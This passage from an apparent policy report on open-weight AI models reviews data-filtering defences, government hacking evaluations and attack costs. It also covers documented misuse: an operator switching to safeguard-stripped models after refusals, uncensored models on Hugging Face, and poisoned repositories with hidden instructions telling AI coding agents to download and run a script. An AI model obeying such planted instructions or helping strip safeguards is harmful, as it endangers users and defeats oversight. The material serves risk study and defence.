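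O'Brien and colleagues concede that 300 million tokens is "not a very large amount". Someone who can run a hundred training steps already has the chips, software and skill to run thousands more. The researchers think a lack of good training text is likely to limit attackers more than a lack of computing. Their own attack text was fairly harmless, and it came from a research project that had spent more than $200,000 on datasets and tests. Text useful for making weapons might be much harder to put together.

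That is plausible, but nobody has measured how much such a dataset would cost or how well a model would learn from a poor one. Casper and colleagues, several of whom also worked on *Deep Ignorance*, say it is unclear whether data would be a real obstacle. Once one group had assembled the text, it could share the text or the retrained weights, and others would not have to repeat the work. A facility cap also does not affect who can collect documents.

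### Text supplied by the user

A filtered model can still use information supplied in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and tested models on them with and without the relevant abstract. The filtered models did well when given the abstract. An attacker who has the right papers may therefore not need to fine-tune the model.

One post-training protection, which scrambles how a model processes the subject, stopped models from using supplied text. Combining it with filtering also made the models more resistant to several other attacks. But no combination withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text.

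This limit matters less if the user has to find the text, because a person who can find a paper that answers the question can read it without the model's help. The danger is greater in long projects, where someone has to know what to look for and which sources to trust. Human experts search their own fields better than novices do, and the same may be true of AI models, but Casper and colleagues know of no direct test. If it is true, a filtered model with a search tool would still be a worse assistant than one trained on the subject.

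### Larger models and other subjects

The *Deep Ignorance* models are far smaller than Kimi K3, and they had no training in conversation or long tasks. Three studies in 2026 trained even smaller models, at several sizes, to see how the effect of filtering changes with model size.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and trained models from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. Removing individual medical words and phrases from the training data preserved more of the models' knowledge of related biology than removing whole documents. The largest model filtered this way predicted medical text no better than an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing, compared with about one thirtieth when whole documents were removed. With both methods, the effect grew with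 the size of the model.

They also answered the common objection that a model ignorant of a subject can't learn to decline questions about it. After refusal training, the model whose training data had medical words removed refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model. The model whose data had whole medical documents removed did poorly, refusing harmless questions almost as often as medical ones.

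The results on resistance to attack are less encouraging. Retraining the largest word-filtered model to recover the removed knowledge took 13 times as many tokens as undoing a leading unlearning method, but retraining the document-filtered one took only one and a half times as many. As models grow, filtering removes more knowledge relative to an ordinary model, but restoring it takes a smaller share of the computing spent on the original training.

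Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, used models of up to 5 billion parameters and text on virology, cybersecurity and nuclear physics. Larger filtered models were more resistant to an attack that used about half a million tokens. The researchers expected this because the attack stayed the same size while the original training grew. For the 5-billion-parameter model, that attack requires well under a minute of computation on one H100.

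Their study also shows that filtering depends heavily on finding the right documents. When they labelled only half of the training data, the filtered model learned the dangerous subjects about as well as an ordinary model does after 85 percent of its training. Steering each dangerous subject into its own removable part of the network worked better, lowering that figure to 60 percent. A developer could delete those parts before publishing the weights. No one has yet tried this on a leading model, whose training text runs to tens of trillions of tokens in many languages.

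In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered out medical documents, then used some of them at intervals throughout training to make the model worse at predicting medical text. They measured how much retraining each model needed to match an unfiltered one on medical papers. Their one-billion-parameter model needed 100,000 tokens with filtering alone and 2.09 million with the added suppression, about twenty times as many. In their smallest model, the difference was threefold.

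By the rule, that increases the attacker's computing time on one H100 from about two seconds to about half a minute. Glarou and Jaggi call the amounts small. The 2.09 million tokens were 0.01 percent of the original training data. If that proportion held for a model like GLM-5.2, whose predecessor trained on 28.5 trillion tokens, an attacker would need 2.85 billion tokens, which would take about thirty hours on sixteen H100s.

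One filtered model recovered after 100,000 tokens, while the one in *Deep Ignorance* still lacked the filtered-out knowledge after 305 million. The models and subjects differed, and so did the tests. The first test measured how well the model predicted medical papers, which depends partly on vocabulary and style that a model can probably pick up quickly. *Deep Ignorance* tested particular facts, which a model has to encounter before it can learn them. Facts are closer to what an attacker needs, so the *Deep Ignorance* result is probably the better guide to misuse, though it is also the one more favourable to filtering and comes from a single family of models.

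### Hacking ability in Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot used data removal to cut the hacking ability of a leading model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reported that the company announced the cuts on 24 October 2026, amid growing concern about AI-driven attacks.

According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Maier's (2026) summary of the announcement, the company noticed that the model got steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws as training continued. The company traced the improvement to security material in a middle stage of training and to security tasks in the reinforcement learning. For the open release, it removed both and kept the general programming tasks.

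Moonshot then tested the model on recently disclosed flaws in real software, including the Linux kernel, with the software's defences switched on. The model received the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and had three attempts to make the program run code of the model's choosing. The cuts lowered its score from 90.5 to 81 percent, which doubled the share of tasks it failed.

Outsiders can't check these figures because Moonshot has not published the test. Maier mentions no attempt to measure how much further training would be needed to recover the lost points, so the result is some evidence about the effect of removing data but not about tamper resistance.

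There are two reasons to expect less resistance from K3 than from the models in *Deep Ignorance*. O'Brien and colleagues filtered the data from the start of training, whereas the cuts Maier describes came later, when K3 had already learned from earlier training. A model can also learn hacking by practice, so it can recover some of the skill without the documents its developer removed.

Moonshot said it did not want open weights to push the limits of what AI can do in hacking, and that the model remained behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. It also argued that open models help defenders, for example when they check old code that rarely gets a security review. Constantin reports that, by Moonshot's count, DeepSeek's open-weight V4.1-Flash scored 85.7 percent on the same test. Kimi K3.1 Pro would have beaten it by about five points without the cuts, but trails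 it by about five points with them. An attacker can make up that shortfall by downloading DeepSeek's model instead of retraining Moonshot's.

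## Government and laboratory tests of released models

Government institutes in Britain, the United States and Japan have tested several open-weight models independently of their developers. Most of the institutes' published work is on hacking. The best open-weight model they tested in 2026, Zhipu's GLM-5.3, was roughly four to seven months behind the best closed models.

### The hacking tests

The UK's AISI tests particular skills, such as breaking encryption or working out what a program does from its compiled form, with short, self-contained problems it calls narrow cyber tasks. Its comparisons over time use 70 of these tasks. Eighteen require a technical background but little knowledge of security, 25 suit someone with one to three years in the field, 19 suit someone with three to ten years, and eight require an expert. The model gets five attempts at each task and can use up to 2.5 million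 tokens per attempt.

AISI also tests how well models carry out longer attacks on simulated networks called cyber ranges. One of these, "The Last Ones", imitates a company's network of about 20 machines. The model starts with access to the network and has to work through 32 steps, each depending on earlier ones. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete them all. A run stops at 100 million tokens, and the testers count the steps completed.

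ExploitBench tests whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack, or exploit. Seunghyun Lee and David Brumley, of Carnegie Mellon University and the security company Bugcrowd, built it. Earlier benchmarks typically required only a "proof of concept", which shows that a flaw is real but, as Anthropic's *exploit evals* points out, not that an attacker could do any harm with it.

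In ExploitBench, the model receives a faulty version of V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, along with the patch that fixes the fault. It must then build the most powerful exploit it can. The benchmark covers 41 flaws and awards up to 16 points for each. A model earns a few points for making the faulty code crash and full marks for making the program run any code the attacker chooses (arbitrary code execution). Testers usually report the total as a percentage of the maximum.

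### The capability lag in July 2026

AISI published its first estimate of the capability lag in July 2026. It compared each open-weight model's release date with that of the earlier closed model that performed about as well.

| Open-weight model | Test | Closed model of similar ability | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Narrow tasks | Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.5 | just under 7 months |
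| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Narrow tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | The Last Ones | Worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5 | more than 7 months |

AISI summarised these results as a lag of 4 to 7 months, down from the 6 to 10 months it had measured for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. This slightly understates DeepSeek's lag, because V4-Pro did worse on the simulated network than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not among the best closed models for hacking even when it was new.

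The gap probably narrowed, but the evidence is thin. The two ranges overlap, and the newer one is based on two models. AISI also gives less weight to the simulated networks, because it has far fewer of them than narrow tasks. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 of The Last Ones, then stalled. The testers couldn't tell whether it lacked the hacking skill for the next step or had trouble staying on course during a long task.

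The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, reached a similar estimate by a different method. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) combines results from many benchmarks using item response theory, which comes from the study of school examinations. Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the method finds the values that best fit the formula

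probability of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

On CAISI's scale, an extra 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. If one model solves a task half the time, a model 400 points higher should solve it about 91 percent of the time. By this measure, GLM-5.2 was about as good at hacking as Opus 4.6, which again gives a four-month lag. GLM-5.2's overall ability was close to GPT-5.2's, a model six months older.

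A single ability score can hide large differences between skills. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved 70.5 percent of CAISI's hacking puzzles, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved 65.6 percent. On ExploitBench, which tests building exploits, Mythos Preview scored 57.2 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 40.7 percent. GLM-5.2 scored 39.3 percent on the puzzles and 21.4 percent on ExploitBench, so it was much further behind at building exploits than its four-month lag suggests.

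Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had both made unusually large gains in AISI's tests that April. AISI warned that it couldn't use its estimate to predict whether open-weight models would match them.

### Kimi K3 on the simulated network

UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 together and published the results on 23 July, a few days before the date by which Moonshot had promised to release the weights. K3 reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable American models.

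K3 finished all 32 steps in one of its ten runs. Four closed models had already completed the network, the best in six or seven runs out of ten. Ten runs are too few to estimate K3's success rate, which could be well under 1 percent or as high as 45 percent. But the successful run shows that a model anyone can now download can carry out a whole attack of this kind. The two institutes concluded that K3 could attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" by itself if someone directed it to and provided the initial access.

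K3 did less well at building exploits. It scored 32 percent on ExploitBench, against 24 percent for GLM-5.2 in the same assessment, but it didn't achieve arbitrary code execution on any of the 41 flaws. The most capable closed models did so on an average of 20. The Last Ones was designed with a route through it, and a model can apparently follow such a route without being able to write the hardest kind of attack code.

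For these comparisons, the testers switched off the closed models' usual filters to measure the most the models could do, but ordinary users get the filtered versions. K3's own safeguards didn't stop it from attempting any of the work. For someone who can't get around the filters, a downloaded model may therefore already be the most capable one available for attacks, even though its measured capability is months behind. SaferAI, a non-profit that tests models, could not finish its hacking benchmark on Claude Opus 4.7 because the model refused so consistently, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

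### GLM-5.3

GLM-5.3, a further-trained version of GLM-5.2, did far better at building exploits than either GLM-5.2 or K3. CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.3 on 17 September 2026, about three weeks after the weights came out. It called the model the most capable open-weight model for hacking so far and put it around four months behind the leading American systems, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found a longer lag using Epoch AI's index of hacking ability, on which GLM-5.3 scored where the best closed models had stood six to seven months earlier.

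On 29 September, Anthropic published results from its own tests. GLM-5.3 produced a working exploit in 50 of 410 attempts (12 percent) and Claude Mythos Preview in 56 (14 percent). If the attempts were independent, two equally good models would differ by at least that much about half the time by chance.

Fasano and colleagues describe Mythos Preview as the first model able to build sophisticated exploits from start to finish without help. Anthropic announced it in April and gave access only to selected defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 flaws in important software. Less than five months later, anyone could download a model that came close to it on Anthropic's test. At least for building exploits, open-weight models had repeated the jump that AISI was unsure about in July.

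Government testers also found a large improvement, which matters because Anthropic is not a neutral judge of a competitor's model. Japan's AI Safety Institute published ExploitBench results on 30 October, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 (*中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価*, 2026). The next table compares them with CAISI's results, as percentages of the maximum score. The figure for Kimi K3 comes from the joint assessment with AISI.

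| Model | CAISI | Japan's AI Safety Institute |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 21.4 | 21.0 |
| Kimi K3 | 32 | not tested |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 38.1 | 32.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 40.7 | not tested |
| GLM-5.3 | about 61 | 52.1 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 57.2 | not tested |

CAISI's figure for GLM-5.3 is higher than the Japanese institute's partly because CAISI gave the model three tries at each flaw and kept the best, while the institute gave it one. For the same reason, the CAISI column may not show that GLM-5.3 is better than Mythos Preview. Zhipu's own figure, 54.4 percent, is close to the Japanese one, so the company doesn't seem to have exaggerated.

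GLM-5.3 looks weaker if only complete successes count. It achieved arbitrary code execution on seven flaws in the Japanese test, while the Center for AI Safety's *ExploitGym and ExploitBench* reports that Mythos Preview did so on 18. The number of attempts may have differed, but GLM-5.3 probably still fails more often at the last and hardest step.

GLM-5.3 is also further behind on long attacks. The security company Irregular tested it on 13 scenarios based on real incidents, in which the model had to choose a route, move between machines and recover from mistakes. It completed three of them at least once, the best result Irregular has recorded for an open-weight model. AsiaOne reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten scenarios in a separate assessment, though the two sets were not identical.

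Some strong open-weight models are newer than GLM-5.3, including Kimi K3.1 Pro, Meta's Muse Spark Open and Amazon's Ergo. Kimi K3.1 Pro solved more than twice as many tasks as K3 in Moonshot's in-house test. Scores on that test don't convert into ExploitBench scores, but a gain of that size suggests that the institutes' summer and autumn results understate the capabilities of the models people can download in December.

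### The cost of an attack run

At the developers' advertised prices, a full 100-million-token run on The Last Ones cost AISI's testers about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, and an estimated $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. The institute didn't buy the open-weight runs from the developers, so it may have paid different amounts for them.

A budget of $1,000 would pay for about 11 runs with Opus, 21 with GLM-5.2 or 840 with V4-Pro. The cheapest runs aren't necessarily the best value, because V4-Pro didn't get as far through the network as the others. The comparison is fairer on narrow tasks that both models in a pair always solved. On those, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task against $15.17 for Opus 4.6, and V4-Pro cost $0.28 against $12.50 for Opus 4.5.

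Runs are cheap enough that an attacker can afford some failures. If K3's true success rate on The Last Ones is one in ten, an attacker would need ten runs on average for one success, and 22 runs for a 90 percent chance of at least one. Ten runs would cost $460 at GLM-5.2's price. An attacker could spread those runs over many poorly defended networks to avoid drawing attention on any one.

Developing exploits is similarly cheap. The Japanese institute estimated that GLM-5.3's attempts at all 41 ExploitBench flaws cost $679, or about $16.57 each, and took 74.5 hours. Eight attempts reached the top tier, arbitrary code execution or a closely related kind of control, at about $85 per success. GLM-5.3 used more tokens than Opus 4.8 to make its first progress on a flaw, but those tokens cost less, $3.70 against $7.26. Anthropic found that a smaller version of the model, GLM-5.3 Flash, built a reliable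 attack on Chrome for $20.40 at Zhipu's prices, according to the French news site Le Fil IA (2026).

A small operator can therefore afford to run these attacks many times. The prices don't include the work of choosing a target and getting into its network, because The Last Ones starts the model with both already done. That work is more likely to hold back a small group than the cost of running the model.

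The operator doesn't need to own any chips either. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2's weights and ran them on rented cloud servers, and a customer with a payment card could do much the same. A run needs little computing. At 2 operations per active weight per token, a run of 100 million tokens takes GLM-5.2 about 8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, which one H100 could do in five and a half hours at 40 percent of its peak speed. Generating text is usually less efficient than that, but even if a run took ten times as long, sixteen H100s could do the computing in about three and a half hours, so the strictest proposed facility cap would still allow several runs a day.

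### Why real attacks could go worse or better

Unlike some real company networks, The Last Ones has no people watching it and no software that blocks suspicious activity. It also doesn't penalise a model for setting off alarms, and its designers made sure that an attack could succeed. A model that finishes it might be caught within minutes on a well-run network, though many organisations have no such defences.

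The Japanese institute notes that it ran V8 by itself in ExploitBench, without the further barriers that surround V8 in a real browser. Taking control of V8 therefore doesn't give an attacker control of the computer. The benchmark also supplies the flaw, so a high score isn't evidence that a model can find new ones.

Some of the high scores may come from memory, because the 41 flaws are public and the models may have seen analyses of some of them, or even finished exploits, during training. Irregular found signs of this in a separate test, in which GLM-5.3 had to find faults the testers had planted in open-source code. Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, reports that code the model had reconstructed from memory contributed to about 80 percent of the successful runs examined, though in some of those runs the code only confirmed what the model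 had already found. Irregular has also seen closed models reconstruct code from memory.

Memorisation during the original training can't easily explain the jump on ExploitBench, because GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 share a base model and were presumably trained on the same text at that stage. The later training could have included the flaws or something close to them. Even memorised exploits can help an attacker, because many organisations are slow to install patches.

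Other features of the tests lower scores. AISI made no special effort to get the most out of the open-weight models and thinks it probably underestimated them slightly. The underestimate can be much larger. When the Japanese institute first ran GLM-5.3 on ExploitBench, the model scored 0.61 points out of 16, well below GLM-5.2's 2.80. The logs showed that GLM-5.3 had submitted nothing for grading on 32 of the 41 flaws. The institute changed three settings that control how the test passes the model's earlier reasoning back to it, and the score rose to 8.34. GLM-5.2 gained only about half a point from the same changes.

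If the institute had published the first result, GLM-5.3 would have looked almost harmless. A low score is therefore much weaker evidence than a high one, particularly for an open-weight model, whose users can keep adjusting their tools indefinitely. The Japanese institute also warns that a model may have an ability that a test did not reveal.

CAISI also tested only the released version of GLM-5.2, not copies modified to stop refusing. This probably made little difference to the exploit-building results, because the model never refused in ten ExploitBench tasks, whose requests gave no sign of a crime. It did refuse most of CAISI's 30 openly malicious questions about hacking. Further training aimed at hacking could raise the scores more, as it did between GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3.

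### Biology

Public testing of biology covers much less. CAISI put sensitive biological questions to GLM-5.2 but graded only whether the model answered and how much relevant detail it gave, not whether its answers were correct. The results are therefore some evidence about the model's refusals but very little about its knowledge. GLM-5.2 answered more often and in more detail than the American models, though less often than the other Chinese models in the test.

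The Next Web reports that SaferAI found GLM-5.2 only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on hacking and biology tasks, and that GLM-5.2 refused none of the biology tasks, which had both harmless and harmful uses. The summary gives no precise figure for the lag and no separate one for biology.

CAISI's general science tests offer some indirect evidence. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 scored 91.4 percent, compared with 92.9 for Mythos Preview and 95.5 for GPT-5.5, both closed models. On harder olympiad problems, GLM-5.2 scored 74.5 percent and Mythos Preview scored 83. Open-weight models apparently answer textbook science questions nearly as well as closed ones.

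Laboratory work needs more than textbook knowledge. OpenAI's gpt-oss, for instance, fell further short of the experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures than on multiple-choice questions. Similar tests of GLM-5.3 or Kimi K3 would reveal more about the danger than more exam scores would. AISI's estimate of the lag covers only hacking, and AISI warns against applying it to other fields.

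## Misuse that has been observed

There is much less evidence of what people have done with adapted open-weight models than of what models can do in tests, and investigators have described few real attacks in detail. One of the fullest accounts, published in November 2026, concerns a single person in Taiwan who used AI agents against hundreds of organisations.

### A lone operator in Taiwan

*BOSSAI*, by the security company Acronis, describes an operator's system of the same name, made up of 12 AI agents with separate but overlapping jobs. Some built and maintained the infrastructure, while others looked for weaknesses and attacked. The targets were in eleven countries and included emergency services, banks, universities, military systems and gambling sites. Acronis confirmed break-ins at universities and emergency services and the theft of medical and other personal data. It found no clear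 aim beyond breaking into as many organisations as possible, presumably for money.

The operator used commercial models to build the system, but those models refused to find or exploit weaknesses. Several would not proceed without proof that the work was legal, which the operator did not provide. Chinese open-source models also refused, and their replies included lectures on the law. The operator then switched to locally run models whose safeguards had been removed.

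The stripped models worked less well. They had too little computing power and made many mistakes. The agents also produced more material than one person could easily check. The operator had told the agents not to ask for guidance, so nobody corrected them when they skipped a Honduran military base as outside their task.

Refusal training evidently hindered this attacker, even in models whose weights anyone can change, because the attacker could get around it only by switching to worse models. But Acronis doesn't know whether the original models would still have refused if someone had invented a convincing excuse, and other researchers have found it easy to bypass GLM-5.3's safeguards through prompting.

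The case is weaker evidence of what stripped models can achieve, because the operator also used open-source software for testing network security, which may explain much of the success of the break-ins. A shortage of chips did hold the operator back, but it was on the scale of one person's equipment, far below anything a facility cap would regulate.

Acronis sells security software, so it benefits when people worry about attacks. But much of its account describes how badly the agents performed, which makes the account more believable.

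### What criminals advertise and what they use

Criminals also sell AI services to each other, and their advertisements are poor evidence of what they have built. One service, Xanthorox, was advertised as a "bespoke, privacy preserving self-hosted AI" that could write malware and phishing messages. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reported in February that it actually ran on several commercial products, including Google's own Gemini. Google disabled the accounts behind it and concluded that criminals struggle to develop their own models. Sellers have a reason to say they have a private model, since buyers would then expect that no provider could watch them or cut them off.

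Other evidence from that period also suggests that criminals preferred commercial models. According to Transmit Security, the security company CrowdStrike found that criminal forums mentioned ChatGPT 550 percent more often than any other model. Mentions don't measure attacks, however, and some people may use "ChatGPT" to mean any chatbot. Attackers also went to some trouble to keep their access to closed models, which they wouldn't have needed to do if they were satisfied with a free download. In its May edition, Google Threat Intelligence Group described groups that registered accounts automatically, pooled them, and replaced them as providers shut them down.

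All this evidence is older than the most capable open-weight models. Zhipu released GLM-5.2 in June. A week later, hackers on Russian-language forums were already discussing how easy it was to get past its safeguards, the security consultant Jason Baker told Axios in *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat*. Roye Bass, who studies ransomware at the security company Halcyon, said that attackers could now make the kind of tools they used to buy from other criminals.

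These remarks show interest but are not evidence of attacks. Baker added that much of the AI-made malware researchers had found in real use wasn't very good, and that few criminals had the skill to use AI at the scale they wanted. His assessment predates GLM-5.3, which is much better at building exploits.

By November, Google Threat Intelligence Group was reporting that attackers increasingly used teams of autonomous agents, as the operator in Taiwan did, instead of simple prompts. However, such teams can run on open or closed models.

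### How many altered models are in circulation

In July 2026, Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models labeled as having their safeguards removed, according to *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) found 8,608 such repositories (collections of model files) from 1,303 accounts in September 2025.

The number of altered models probably didn't decrease between the two counts. Sokhansanj searched for many more labels, including "roleplay", which people also put on models meant for interactive fiction. Neither count includes altered models with ordinary names and descriptions.

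The altered models Sokhansanj counted made up about 0.4 percent of the more than two million models on Hugging Face at the time. Together they had 43.1 million recorded downloads, compared with 38.4 million for a single popular model from Alibaba.

Downloads are also a poor measure of the number of users. One person may download the same model many times, for example whenever they start a new rented machine. On the other hand, a tenth of the repositories had no download figures, and nobody counts copies that people pass on privately.

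Most of these models were small. The most common size was about 8 billion parameters, and more than half of the repositories used a file format designed for home computers. Models of this size are far weaker than those that have worried government testers.

By late 2026, Stokel-Walker had found altered versions of GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro on Hugging Face, some of them openly marketed for attacks. The maker of one claimed that it refused only 7.5 percent of harmful requests, and the makers of another claimed that it had produced working ransomware in tests. Nobody else seems to have checked these claims. The first is plausible, because Anthropic found that GLM-5.3 complied with every harmful request in one set of tests once its safeguards were removed.

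The labels on the older models were mostly accurate. Sokhansanj put 50 harmful requests to 20 altered models and five ordinary ones. On average, the altered models complied at least partly with 80 percent of the requests, and the ordinary ones with 19.2 percent. A model's size made little difference to how readily it complied. This test, too, measured only the models' willingness to help.

In one confirmed case of harm, attackers targeted people looking for models stripped of their safeguards. In November 2026 the security firm Malspark scanned all 3.27 million public model repositories on Hugging Face and found five that someone had rigged to attack users. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) reports that all five were advertised as uncensored. Two carried a program that gives an attacker remote control of a Windows computer, and the other three contained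 instructions for AI coding agents to download and run a script.

The five had been downloaded 2,428 times by 27 November. The number of infected computers is probably much lower, because the two most popular of the five could not launch the hidden program until an update on 26 November.

### How Hugging Face has responded

Hugging Face's policy forbids models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. A model stripped of its safeguards doesn't clearly break that rule, since it will answer questions from novelists as well as criminals. In early October 2026 the company removed a version of GLM-5.3 whose title advertised it for cyberattacks. The same account kept several other altered models on the site, including another version of GLM-5.3 that users can download after accepting conditions. The company did not answer Stokel-Walker's questions about why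 it had removed one model marketed for attacks and left others.

Hugging Face acted faster on the five rigged models, which were plainly malware. *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (Cornelißen, 2026) found that all five were still online on 27 November and that the company had disabled them by 29 November. One of the harmful files remained available from another site, where it had been downloaded 173 times.

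People who know the field disagree about what the company should do. The developer of one tool for removing safeguards told Stokel-Walker that most of the demand comes from legitimate research. Alan Woodward, a security expert at the University of Surrey, agrees that unrestricted models help professionals investigate software flaws, but calls the collection "a natural magnet for the bad guys". Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics and games technology, thinks the benefits don't justify the risk.

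Woodward points out that determined criminals can remove safeguards themselves. Taking down altered models would therefore mainly affect people who lack the skill or patience to do that, and there may be many of them. Takedowns would be fairly easy to start because downloads are concentrated. In Sokhansanj's data, five accounts were responsible for 61 percent of downloads and twenty for 86 percent. But as with LLaMA, copies already on people's machines would remain.

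### Why few known cases prove little

A company that monitors its closed model can publish the misuse it finds. Google learned of many of the cases in its reports through such monitoring. In September 2026, it became public that someone had used Claude in ways that could support work on biological weapons, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. If the same person had used a downloaded model on a private computer, no company would have had a record of it.

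Travis Lanham, a founder of the security company Armadin, told Axios that someone who attacks with a local model operates "with zero visibility to any provider or defender". Providers and defenders cannot see the attacker's prompts or the model's answers, but the attack still leaves traces on the victim's network.

The effect on the published record is simple to write down:

known cases = actual cases × share that come to light

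The small number of confirmed cases of misuse of open models is compatible with either a serious problem or a minor one, because nobody knows what share of cases comes to light. Suppose one in five serious misuses of closed models is discovered, but only one in 500 for open models run privately. A hundred known cases with closed models would then imply about 500 actual cases, and so would a single known case with an open model. If one in ten private misuses were discovered instead, that single case would imply about ten.

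Traces at the victim's end may reveal little about which model was used. In May, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported that criminals planning a mass attack had an exploit for a previously unknown flaw in a popular administration tool. Google was highly confident that an AI model had helped to find and exploit the flaw, because the code contained textbook-style explanations and an invented severity score. But it could say only that the model probably wasn't Gemini, so it could have been an open-weight model or a competitor's closed one.

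A broad rise in attacks would be visible whichever models caused it, but it would be hard to tell how much open models contributed. CrowdStrike counted 89 percent more attacks by AI-using adversaries in 2025, but that figure doesn't separate open models from closed ones.

The few open-weight cases that come to light may also be unrepresentative. Acronis could study the operator in Taiwan so closely because the whole system ran in one environment and was open to inspection. A more careful attacker would be harder to find and might get better results from the same models. Known cases could therefore make attackers who use open-weight models look clumsier than they usually are.

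Evidence of misuse also arrives late, because investigations and prosecutions often take longer than the little more than three months that GLM-5.3's weights had been public by early December 2026. Searches of suspects' computers would provide some of the best evidence, since a downloaded model leaves large files, but police would have to record which models they find for anyone to count them.

### Whether terrorists would use such models

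Tech Against Terrorism, which ran the benchmark of terrorist requests, had by July 2026 also counted more than 30 real plots or attacks in which AI gave practical help. These cases involved at least 11 AI tools and were linked to more than 70 deaths. It published these totals without saying how many of the cases involved open-weight models. The death count doesn't measure AI's contribution, because some of the attackers might have killed as many people without it.

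Andrew Glazzard, David McIlhatton and Paul Martin argued in 2026 that AI makes terrorists more efficient without transforming what they can do, and that many predicted threats rest on worst-case reasoning rather than on what terrorists have done. Terrorists have historically chosen tools that are cheap, simple, easy to get and easy to adapt. A related argument is that a lack of information rarely stops an attacker, since a motivated person can find most of it with a search engine. A plotter who has instructions still needs materials, practical skill and a way to avoid notice.

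Tech Against Terrorism accepts most of the sceptics' account of how terrorists choose tools but draws the opposite conclusion, because a model stripped of its safeguards and run on a private computer is cheap, simple, easy to get and easy to adapt. It requires no account and keeps no records that a company could give the police, and no provider can withdraw it. The organisation answers the objection about search engines by arguing that a model can also correct mistakes, answer follow-up questions and encourage a hesitant person over months. It worries most about individuals who radicalise themselves online, because they can adopt a new tool without having to persuade a group.

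The reply is strong on privacy but omits the trade-off between privacy and capability. The models that are cheap and simple to run at home are small, so they know less and make more mistakes. The largest open-weight models need a server that costs far more than most plotters could spend, and someone able to set it up. Tech Against Terrorism expects that somebody may offer a large model stripped of its safeguards as an online service from a country with permissive laws. Customers would not need their own server, but they would again depend on a company that could watch them, keep records or cooperate with the police.

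Such services were rare on the mainstream market in October 2025, when Sokhansanj found only one uncensored model among 529 on OpenRouter, a large marketplace for running models. So for now, a would-be attacker who wants privacy usually has to settle for a weaker model. That disadvantage shrinks as developers fit more ability into models that run on one graphics chip, and by the sceptics' own criteria, terrorists would then have good reason to adopt such models.

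## Stolen weights: security assessments and known incidents

Attackers can also steal capable weights from a developer's facility. Nobody has publicly confirmed the theft of a leading closed model's weights, but many security specialists doubt that any developer could stop a determined government from stealing them. A successful thief would skip the large training run that a facility cap restricts.

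### Months of computing in one file

Training a leading model takes months on a large cluster and produces a file of weights that anyone with access can copy. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a study by the American research organisation RAND, focuses on this file. A rival would need the developer's computing, data and research methods to reproduce a model, but a thief with the weights needs only chips to run them and the design of the network, which RAND thinks the thief might work out from the weights.

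The size of a model's weights gives some protection against theft. Kimi K3's compressed weights are 1.4 terabytes and would take about three hours to copy over a connection of one gigabit per second. If the developer limited outgoing traffic to one megabyte per second, copying would take sixteen days, and the security team would have much longer to notice.

RAND's experts argued heatedly about limits on how fast data can leave the machines that hold a model's weights. Some thought them extremely useful, while others thought them ineffective and a serious obstacle to ordinary work. A service that writes a million tokens per second sends out roughly 4 megabytes of text per second, and a limit loose enough to allow that would also let 1.4 terabytes of weights out in about four days. Limits therefore work better on machines that only store the weights than on those that serve customers.

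### RAND's five security levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts, including security staff at leading AI companies and in government. It listed 38 ways to gain access to a model's weights, from cracking passwords to bribing employees and breaking in with weapons. Attackers have already used most of these methods against other targets. RAND then defined five security levels, based on which attackers a system at each level could probably stop.

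| Level | Attackers the system should stop | Examples of measures |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Multifactor login, basic access controls |
| 2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights kept only on servers, outside security reviews |
| 3 | Crime syndicates, terrorist organisations, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Staff use the weights only through software that hinders copying; two independent layers of security |
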